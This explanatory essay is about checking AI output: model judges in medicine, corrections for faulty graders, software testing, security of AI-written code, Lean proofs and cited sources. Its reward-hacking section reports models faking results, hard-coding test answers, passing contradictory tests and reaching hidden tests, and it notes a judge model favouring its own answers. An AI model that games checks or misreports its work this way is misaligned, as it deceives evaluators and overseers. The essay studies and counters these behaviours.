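*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with doctors. It used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, a medical AI service. A group of 149 doctors compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence and three general AI models without knowing which system had written them. Each general model also judged the same pairs.

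The model judges mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the order of the others. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Tau averaged 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. The physicians had ranked GPT-5.5 last, but as a judge it favoured its own answers. Combining the three judges gave −0.07, so pooling them did not cancel their errors. With only four systems to rank, a single swapped pair changes tau a lot. OpenEvidence, which came out best, also sent out the survey, although it had agreed the plan with the researchers.

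Length may affect the ratings too. AlpacaEval, a benchmark that relies on a model judge, gained a length correction in 2024 because the judge favoured longer answers. Feng and colleagues found that the physicians also tended to rate any system as more accurate when its answer was the longer of the two. The longer answers may have been better, but if they weren't, the human reference has the same bias as the model judge.

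People also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match them. Two physicians who compared the same answers agreed 74–77% of the time. In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), agreement scores on complex medical reasoning ranged from 0.47 to 0.71 between models and physicians, and from 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model judging research reports agreed with individual experts more often (68%) than two experts agreed with each other (58%), though the test used only ten pairs of reports.

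A judge can agree with people on most responses and still miss every error. In one check described in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a model judge agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105 responses, but it had passed all 105, including the three that the researchers considered inaccurate.

### Correcting for a faulty grader

A better description of a judge needs two numbers. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If *t* is the share of answers that are truly correct, the share that the judge passes is

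*observed = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)*,

because some correct answers pass and so do some wrong ones. Solving for *t* gives

*t = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*.

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes using it for language models that act as judges.

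Suppose a judge passes 95% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and fails 80% of wrong ones (its specificity). If it passes 60% of a model's answers, the corrected rate is (0.60 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40/0.75, or about 53%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 533 are correct and 467 wrong. The judge passes about 507 of the correct ones and 93 of the wrong ones, for a total of 600.

The calculation is the same as for melamine. The 20% of wrong answers that pass are the blank, which must be subtracted from the score. The 0.75 is the recovery, because each extra correct answer raises the score by only three quarters of an answer.

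The correction depends on accurate estimates of the two error rates. If the researchers estimated the specificity from 50 wrong answers, it could easily be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.91, and the corrected rate anywhere from 45% to 59%. When sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, as with the judge that passed everything, the formula divides by zero. Such a judge's score contains no information about the model, so it can't be corrected.

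### When the errors depend on the model being graded

The formula assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on every model's answers. Suppose the model above, which is really right 53.3% of the time, is compared with a second model that is right only 50% of the time but writes more persuasive wrong answers. The judge passes 30% of the second model's wrong answers instead of 20%, so that model's observed score is 62.5%. Correcting this score with the original error rates gives 56.7%. That puts the weaker model 3.3 points ahead when it is really 3.3 points behind, a larger false lead than in the raw scores.

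*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows with real data that correcting a judge's verdicts can make a comparison between two models less accurate. On biology exam questions with known answers, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Mistral Large judged the answers, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where a sum of 1 is no better than chance.

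Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false result, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, PPI++, starts with people's grades for a sample of one model's answers and uses the judge's verdicts on the rest only to reduce noise. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points.

Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates for each model and making weaker claims when those rates differ. That isn't always enough. On mathematics questions, the shared correction put Gemma behind by 9 points, even though the two models were almost tied and the judge's error rates looked similar for both.

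Researchers don't always have the labels to check a test on every kind of case they use it for. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether two reviewers had made similar comments on a paper, and corrected the totals using the model's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968). The labelled sample included no pairs in which both reviewers were human, so applying the same error rates to those pairs was, in the paper's words, a "plausible but untested assumption".

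### A reference standard for hard AI tasks

Somebody would first have to establish each answer by methods that don't share sources of error, as the producers of certified materials do. This is expensive when one problem takes an expert several days. A strong model can help, because a mismatch between its answer and the reference answer is a reason to recheck the problem. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, while testing models on the benchmark, Epoch found faults in two problems that some models should have been credited with solving. But if the model and the reference give the same wrong answer, there is no mismatch to prompt a recheck.

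The standard would also need many wrong answers so that researchers could measure how many the grader lets through. Estimating a specificity near 0.80 to within five points takes about 250 wrong answers. The sample of 105 responses contained three, and at that rate researchers would have to label more than 8,000 responses to find 250. Finding enough gets harder as models make fewer mistakes.

Researchers could write wrong answers on purpose, but these may be easier to spot than models' own mistakes, which is the commutability problem again. A judge's error rates on one model's answers may not hold for the next model's, so the standard would need new answers, labeled by experts, for each model whose answers the judge grades. A foundry can use the same certified iron for years, but a published question may end up in a model's training data, so the standard would also have to stay secret.

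Some tasks have no agreed value to certify. When two specialists compared the same pair of medical answers, they disagreed about a quarter of the time. A larger panel would show how opinions are split, but a majority of doctors can be wrong about what would help the patient.

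## Unit tests and other checks that run the output

Two programmers who disagree about what a program does can run it and find out, which two doctors who disagree about a treatment usually can't do. But when the clinic manager tries her reminder script on invented patients, she learns only how it handles those patients, so how much a test reveals depends heavily on which inputs the tester chooses.

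### Four ways to test one function

Suppose the script contains a function that splits a long reminder into texts of at most 160 characters. The AI system's first version is:

```
def split(message):
    if len(message) <= 160:
        return [message]
    return [message[:160], message[160:]]
```

It returns a short message whole, and otherwise returns the first 160 characters and then the rest.

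A unit test runs one small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an answer the tester worked out beforehand. A programmer might write two for this function, one checking that a 5-character message comes back as one piece and the other that a 200-character message comes back as pieces of 160 and 40 characters. The function passes both.

A hidden test works the same way, except that whoever writes the code can't see it. Suppose the hidden test uses a message of 400 characters. The function returns pieces of 160 and 240, and the test fails because the second piece is too long. The AI system needn't have cheated to produce this version, since nothing in the two visible examples requires a third piece. A corrected version keeps cutting until the remainder fits:

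```
def split(message):
    pieces = []
    while len(message) > 160:
        pieces.append(message[:160])
        message = message[160:]
    pieces.append(message)
    return pieces
```

In property-based testing, the programmer writes rules that every correct result must obey, and a tool generates random inputs. Koen Claessen and John Hughes popularised the method with QuickCheck, published in 2000. Two rules suit this function: the pieces must join to form the original message, and no piece may exceed 160 characters. Suppose the tool tries 300 messages with random lengths from 0 to 1,000 characters. The first version breaks the second rule whenever a message is longer than 320, about two thirds of the time. The corrected version passes all 300 tests.

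Mutation testing checks the tests themselves, much as a chemist adds a known amount of melamine to a sample to see how much the procedure finds. A tool plants a small bug in a copy of the program, called a mutant, and runs all the tests on it. If they all pass, the tests have a gap. (Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so a good set of tests may still leave a few undetected.)

Here the tool might change `>` to `>=`. The mutant behaves differently from the original only when the message length is a multiple of 160. It then adds an empty piece at the end, and the patient receives a blank text. The mutant passes every test so far and satisfies both rules. The programmer can add a third rule, that only an empty message may produce an empty piece. But the bug affects six of the 1,001 possible lengths, so 300 random messages would miss it about 16% of the time. A unit test with a message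 of exactly 160 characters would catch it every time.

All these tests use a limit of 160 characters per text. Mobile networks allow that many only if every character comes from a basic, mostly Latin set, and a single Chinese character lowers the limit to 70. Even a proof that covered every input would not catch this error if it used the same limit.

### The three-over-n limit

If a function fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, it would pass 300 in a row only 4.9% of the time. A tester who sees 300 passes and no failures can therefore be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. In general, the limit is roughly

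*3/n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million passes. The inputs must be independent, since 300 near-copies of one message are worth little more than one test.

The limit also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. The mutant fails on 0.6% of random lengths, which is within the limit. But if a staff member trims the standard reminder to exactly 160 characters to fit it in one text, the mutant sends every patient an extra blank text.

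An attacker makes rare flaws more dangerous because he looks for the inputs that trigger them. Random testing will almost never reveal a flaw that affects one input in a billion, but he needs to find such an input only once.

### Patches that pass and still need work

Maintainers of a large software project want new code that is correct and that others can read and change later. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with this wider standard. An agent, meaning an AI model that uses tools and works through a task on its own, attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and passed the original programmers' tests, which it could not see, 38% of the time.

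METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions and found none ready to merge into the project. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three lacked adequate documentation, and one did not work correctly. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed. The original programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task, so the agent's work was still useful.

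METR (2026) ran a larger study with four maintainers, the people who decide which patches a project accepts. They came from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified and reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who wrote them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had accepted years before, and this time accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore scaled the results so that 68% counted as 100%.

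Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models' merge rate was 24 percentage points below their test score (35 points without the adjustment). Some rejections were only about style, which the tests were not meant to measure. In other cases, the patch broke other code or failed to fix the reported bug, and the tests missed the problem.

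The models in this study are from 2024 and 2025. Each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

### Working code with security flaws

A maintainer can see poor style by reading the code, but a security flaw is easier to overlook because the program works normally until somebody attacks it. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) gives the example of programs that reassemble network messages from fragments. The instructions included a rule about overlapping fragments, which an attacker can use to corrupt a message. Three programs written by the model Kimi-2.6 did not follow the rule but passed the full public test suite, and 22 of 25 conclusive attacks on them succeeded. Under a different setup, the same model wrote programs that checked for overlap, and only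 2 of 27 attacks succeeded.

Test feedback can make code less secure. Attacks on web programs written by MiniMax-2.5 succeeded 25% of the time when the model worked without tests and 42% of the time when it could revise its code until the tests passed.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent measurement, uses 450 programming tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The task descriptions specify what the code should do but don't mention security. One set of hidden tests checks whether the code works, and another attacks it. Code from six leading agents worked on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure on only 25.1% of tasks. Depending on where that agent fell in the range for working code, 66% to 73% of its working programs were insecure.

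Wu and colleagues chose tasks where human programmers had already made a security mistake, and favoured the difficult ones, so their results don't show that most AI-written code has a serious flaw. But the problem isn't limited to such tasks. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review, reports that on BaxBench, a benchmark of web-server programs, attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked correctly.

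In one study the review describes, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Some flaws are easy to see once someone looks. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found ten cases in which an agent had written a password or signing key directly into the program, often alongside login code that was otherwise correct.

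Asking for secure code has not been a reliable fix. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 186 features that human programmers had first written insecurely. The best agent's code worked for 57% of the features, and both worked and was secure for 11.8%. Prompts that pointed out the likely weakness improved security but reduced the share of code that worked by 7 percentage points.

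### Models that satisfy the tests without doing the task

AI companies commonly train models by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends on whether the tests pass, training also rewards passing them without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. A model may edit the tests, invent a result that a later step depends on, or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. Like adding melamine to milk, these methods raise the test result without improving the quality.

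*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that they could do honestly or by taking shortcuts. In one task, an agent had to train a small model and report its accuracy. The automatic check confirmed only that the model file existed and that the report contained numbers, so the agent submitted an empty file and made up the numbers.

Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design and initial training as R1-Zero but relied much less on reinforcement learning afterwards, had a rate of 0.6%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison suggests that reinforcement learning increases exploits but doesn't prove it.

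The zeros are a real example of the limit on what passes can show. Thaman calculated that the true rate for the two Claude models could have been as high as 1.3%. On harder versions of the same tasks, their measured rates were 1.8% and 1.2%. Neither increase is large enough to be certain on its own, but the rate rose for all 13 models.

Searching for the best test score can favour a fake over an honest attempt. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents had to build large programs. They could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that used several features together. One agent wrote a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure replaced it with a 2,900-line table of stored answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

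Such deliberate exploits were rare in SpecBench. More often, features worked alone but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. SpecBench counts any gap between the visible and hidden scores as reward hacking, but much of what it counts looks more like incomplete work.

Models cheat on tests far more often when they have no honest way to pass. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, changed existing tests to contradict the task description and told the models to follow the description, so any pass broke the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks in one set based on real software projects, and 54% in another where the tests also contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with one altered test, it passed 2.9%.

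*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found the same contrast without planting contradictions. Three commercial coding agents wrote test answers into their code on 0% to 2.1% of 145 clear problems. Each did so on two to four of the nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers (22% to 44%). Faulty tests, which audits have found in many benchmarks, may therefore lead agents to exploit them, as well as reject correct work.

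### Three time horizons for one model

METR (2026) showed how much cheating can affect a measurement when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of tasks it completes half the time, with length measured by the time a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. For example, it used intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests, and on another task it found hidden source code that described the expected answer.

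| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have done some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with answers it did not work out. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for a model this capable. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its strongest rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

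### Remedies and their measured effects

Hiding the tests is the simplest remedy for cheating. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, it reduced cheating to almost zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them preserved most of their honest performance, but they could still write code that recognised the test inputs. Hidden tests can also give wrong results. Gabor and colleagues found three solutions by Claude Code that passed the visible and hidden tests with a shortcut that would fail on other inputs, and a few honest solutions that failed a hidden test. Hiding tests also fails if the model can get at them, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

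In SpecBench, adding tests of the same kind as the hidden ones to the visible set reduced the gap between visible and hidden scores from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler task.

Other changes are to the model's instructions or computer environment. The first four rows of this table come from Zhong and colleagues, whose tasks could not be solved honestly, and the last comes from Thaman.

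| Change | Model | Exploit rate before | Exploit rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to stop if the tests contradict the task | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| The same | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Let the model hand a faulty task to a person | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| The same | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Protect files and check each step | Average of 13 models | 6.5% | 0.8% |

None of these changes reduced honest performance much. In Thaman's experiment, for example, success on the tasks went from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The first two changes depend on the model following instructions, and the option to hand over a task had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Protecting files doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, but someone has to think of each weakness first. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) proposes automating that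 work. One AI agent looks for a way to cheat the check, a second repairs the check, and a third confirms that an honest solution still passes.

The remaining option is to review the work itself, often using another model to flag suspicious cases. On the clear problems in EvilGenie, GPT-5 as a judge raised one false alarm and missed no known exploit, though there were only 12 exploits across all the problems. In ImpossibleBench, model judges detected 86–89% of cheating on short puzzles but only 42–65% on larger software tasks.

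People can then check a random sample, including cases that nothing flagged. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. But by the three-over-*n* rule, up to about 6% of unflagged runs could still contain one. Since the automatic rules flagged about 6.5% of runs before the environment became stricter, they could have missed nearly as many exploits as they found. Reviewing 300 unflagged runs and finding no exploits would have lowered that limit to 1%.

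## Formal proofs and the specifications they depend on

If a program passes 300 random tests, it probably fails on fewer than 1% of similar inputs. A proof can show that it never fails, but then someone has to check the proof, which can be very hard. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on it and were only 99% certain that it was right, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales then had a computer check every step, a project that took from 2003 to 2014.

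### What the kernel checks

Hales needed a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The one mathematicians use most is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created at Microsoft in 2013. It has a large shared library of checked mathematics called Mathlib.

In Lean, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Applying the function to a proof of A gives a proof of B. Before accepting this, Lean checks that the A in the function matches the A in the proof it is applied to. Every step of a proof, however complicated, reduces to a small set of rules like this one.

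People and AI systems rarely write out every step of a Lean proof. They give short commands, and a large part of Lean called the elaborator fills in the steps. A much smaller part, the kernel, then checks the result rule by rule. If the author or the elaborator makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the proof. The reader therefore doesn't have to trust the prover or follow the argument, which is useful when the prover is an AI model that makes thousands of wrong attempts.

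### What the reader still has to trust

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. Lean has had a bug that could let it accept a proof of a false statement, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). One such bug is enough to make every statement provable, because any statement follows from a contradiction. An AI model trained to get proofs accepted might find another, much as other models found ways around programmers' tests.

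The reader also relies on the axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, but an author can add more. A placeholder named `sorry` lets an unfinished proof compile with a warning, so a careful checker lists every axiom a proof uses. The computer must also work properly. The formal statement and its definitions must mean what the author intended, which the kernel cannot check.

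In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib certified it in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

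| What the reader trusts | How it could fail | What the checkers did |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | It accepts a false proof | Ran several independent checkers, written in different programming languages |
| Axioms | The author has added a false one | Confirmed that the proof uses only the three standard axioms |
| Computer | A fault or malicious code changes the result | Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file, and the checkers ran on a copy that could not execute anything |
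| Statement and definitions | They differ from the real conjecture | Used the version already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted, and confirmed with two tools that this was the theorem proved |

Independent checkers can share a mistake, as Knight and Leveson's 27 student programs did. Two of the checkers therefore come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Those proofs assume ordinary set theory, as most mathematicians do. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran some of the checks, put the chance of a problem at about zero. Alpöge himself does not fully understand the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

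### A sorting function that returns nothing

A specification is the formal statement of what a program or proof is supposed to establish. Suppose the clinic manager wants a function that sorts appointment times, and specifies only that the output must be in order. This Lean program meets her specification:

```
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
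```

The function ignores its input and returns an empty list. The theorem states that the output is always in order, which is true because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The kernel correctly accepts the proof.

She also needs to require that the output is a rearrangement of the input, with each time appearing as often as before. In Lean this is `(sort xs).Perm xs`. If she required only that every time in the input appear in the output, a program given 3, 3 and 1 could return 1 and 3, and lose one of the two patients booked for three o'clock. For a list of numbers, only one output is both ordered and a rearrangement of the input, so any program that meets both conditions returns the right answer.

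The program might still be too slow to be useful, because it could try every rearrangement until it reached an ordered one. Twenty appointments have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 77 years. If she cares about speed, she has to include it in the specification.

A specification can also be too weak because of what it assumes. If it assumes that messages have fewer than zero characters, any program satisfies it, because no such messages exist.

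### Reading the statement instead of the proof

Before formal proof, the correctness of a long argument was a credence attribute for almost everyone. A proof assistant makes it a search attribute, but people who can't read Lean still have to trust that the formal statement matches the intended one. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis fits on one line.

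Even a short statement can mislead. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *aⁿ + bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. It looks right but is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that made the theorem easier would be more dangerous, because the proof would succeed.

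Some statements are long because Mathlib lacks the definitions they need. Axiom, a start-up, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite groups. The theorem's statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest definitions carefully.

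He thinks the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. This reasoning works for some errors. If the definition of one group were wrong, the real group would be missing from the list, and the theorem that every finite simple group is on the list would be false. But if an error added a spurious group, the theorem would still be true, and the proof would not reveal the error.

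Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a hurried effort to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage. A wrong definition in a shared library could do such damage, for example, because it affects every later theorem that uses it.

### What seL4 and CompCert guarantee

Programmers were proving software correct years before AI models could help. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that its C code does exactly what its specification requires, and in particular never crashes. Testing had found 16 faults in the code before the proof began, and the proof work found another 144.

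Klein and colleagues spent about 2.2 person-years designing and writing the 8,700 lines of C, and about 20 on the proof, including building tools that later projects could reuse. De Moura similarly recalls in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that proving software correct used to cost ten times as much as building it, which made it worthwhile only in critical areas such as cryptography.

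The seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, some assembly code and the processor were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let an ordinary program read memory reserved for the operating system. seL4's developers had to add a defence for those processors, although nothing was wrong with their C code.

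Xavier Leroy's CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the translated program behaves as the original one should. In 2009 Leroy estimated that it took about three person-years and 42,000 lines. About 76% of the lines were proof. Another 10% defined what programs in the various languages mean, and an outsider has to read that part to know what the proof guarantees.

Yang and colleagues, whose random programs exposed hundreds of compiler bugs, also tested CompCert. They found faults in the early stages of the compiler, which the proof did not cover. Another fault arose because the formal description of a processor omitted a limit on the size of numbers in its instructions. They found none of the bugs in the proved middle part that they had found in every other compiler. By early 2011, after six years of processor time, the newest version of CompCert was the only compiler they had tested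 in which they could no longer find a wrong translation.

### AI-written proofs and verified code

In 2025, AI models were much better at writing programs than at proving them correct. On Verina, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, the best model wrote correct code for well over half the tasks and adequate specifications for about half. It completed fewer than 5% of the proofs with one attempt at each.

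By early 2026 a general-purpose AI model had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. It had also proved that compressing data smaller than 1 gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes) and then decompressing it returns the original at every compression level (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). In a talk that March, de Moura had described the proof as covering every possible input, but the size limit applies. The theorem would also be true of a program that returned the data unchanged without compressing it. The evidence that the new library compresses data comes from the ordinary test suite, which it also passed.

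Progress in pure mathematics was even faster. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* reports that Anthropic's AI formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and that Axiom's agents turned a reference work of about 7,654 pages into 16 million lines of Lean, or about 2,100 lines per page. When Buzzard tried to check Anthropic's 13 million lines, his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores. Most readers will therefore rely on someone else's report that such a proof compiles, although anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the check.

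Translation is harder to assess than proof, because no kernel checks whether a formal statement matches an English one. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh examined a popular benchmark of competition problems. Earlier work had reported success rates of up to 97% for translating problems into Lean and 69% for proving the translated statements. If those rates were independent, a system that did both should solve about 67%. The best combination solved 36% when a proof counted only if its formal statement matched the original problem. The paper attributes much of the drop to mismatches between the benchmark's formal and English statements, which differed for more than half of the problems.

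### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about three hours of computing on its ChatGPT Pro service, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. According to Buzzard, three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

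A paper can come with Lean code that does not prove its main theorem. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, or 13%, the code does not even state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

The largest claims included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can approximately solve. Mathematicians had not confirmed these claims when they appeared, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. One of them, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8, now has strong support from elsewhere. The Riemann hypothesis implies it, so Alpöge's proof of the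 hypothesis shows that the claim is true, but not that OpenAI's argument for it is sound.

Later in October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI kept the proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it, so outsiders could not check it.

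### The Navier–Stokes proof and its paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed becoming infinite. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its AI had proved that this can happen. It published a 166-page paper and a Lean proof.

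Mathematicians ran the Lean proof through checkers they had built themselves, and it passed. The Clay institute soon said the problem had "apparently been settled", but promised to take its time reviewing the proof. OpenAI's proof involves a fluid pushed by an outside force, which Clay's official problem allows. The proof leaves open whether a fluid can break down without such a force. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed to have proved that it can. They had not yet released a data file needed to check a key step, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

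In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's Lean proof with the paper it accompanied and found that they differ. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of the input, while the Lean code needs five, which makes the Lean result weaker. Another estimate has a different bound and a different method of proof.

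They show this with a simple example. The polynomial *x³ − x² − x + 1* is never negative when *x* is at least −1. Their written proof factors it as *(x − 1)(x + 1)²*, which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the factored form equals −1. When they asked a chatbot to turn this proof into Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. An AI system that revises its Lean code until it compiles doesn't have to preserve the original argument, and must replace it if it is wrong.

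Bastounis and his coauthors do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore much better supported than the individual steps in the paper. A mathematician who used the four-derivative lemma, assuming that Lean had checked it, would be relying on a result that the code does not prove.

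Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, but people can still check a particular translation. *Unit* (2026) proposes making this easier by matching each named step of a detailed written proof to a counterpart in the formal one, so that a reader can compare them side by side.

### What a specification can express

A programmer can formally specify that a list is in order, that a program never writes outside its own memory, or that it finishes within a certain number of steps. She can also specify that one program can't read another's data, but the specification covers only the routes she describes. The formal description of a processor, for example, may leave out a flaw that an attacker uses.

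For the clinic's reminder script, the manager could specify that every patient with an appointment in two days gets exactly one text. A proof that the script meets this specification would rule out the bug that skips foreign phone numbers. It could not show that the numbers in the clinic's records are correct or that fewer patients will miss their appointments, because both depend on the world outside the program. Similarly, the Navier–Stokes proof is about equations, not real water, which never moves infinitely fast.

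Nobody has a formal definition of a good explanation either. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told NPR that he found it very difficult to extract any understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

Lean also can't check where a result came from. OpenAI reported that a single prompt to a single AI agent had produced nearly every paper in the October release. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advised treating that claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. Experts who read an earlier OpenAI release told Scientific American that two of the release's most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

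## Cited sources as evidence a reader can check

Lean can check hardly any of the claims in an ordinary AI answer, so readers mostly rely on links to sources instead. Suppose an AI tells the clinic manager that texts sent two days ahead cut missed appointments by 38%, and links to a journal article. She needs to know four things before she relies on this claim.

The article has to exist, and a link lets her check that with one click instead of a few minutes' search. It also has to support the claim, so she must find the passage about two-day reminders and see whether the figure is 38%. That might take ten minutes, or one if the answer quotes the passage.

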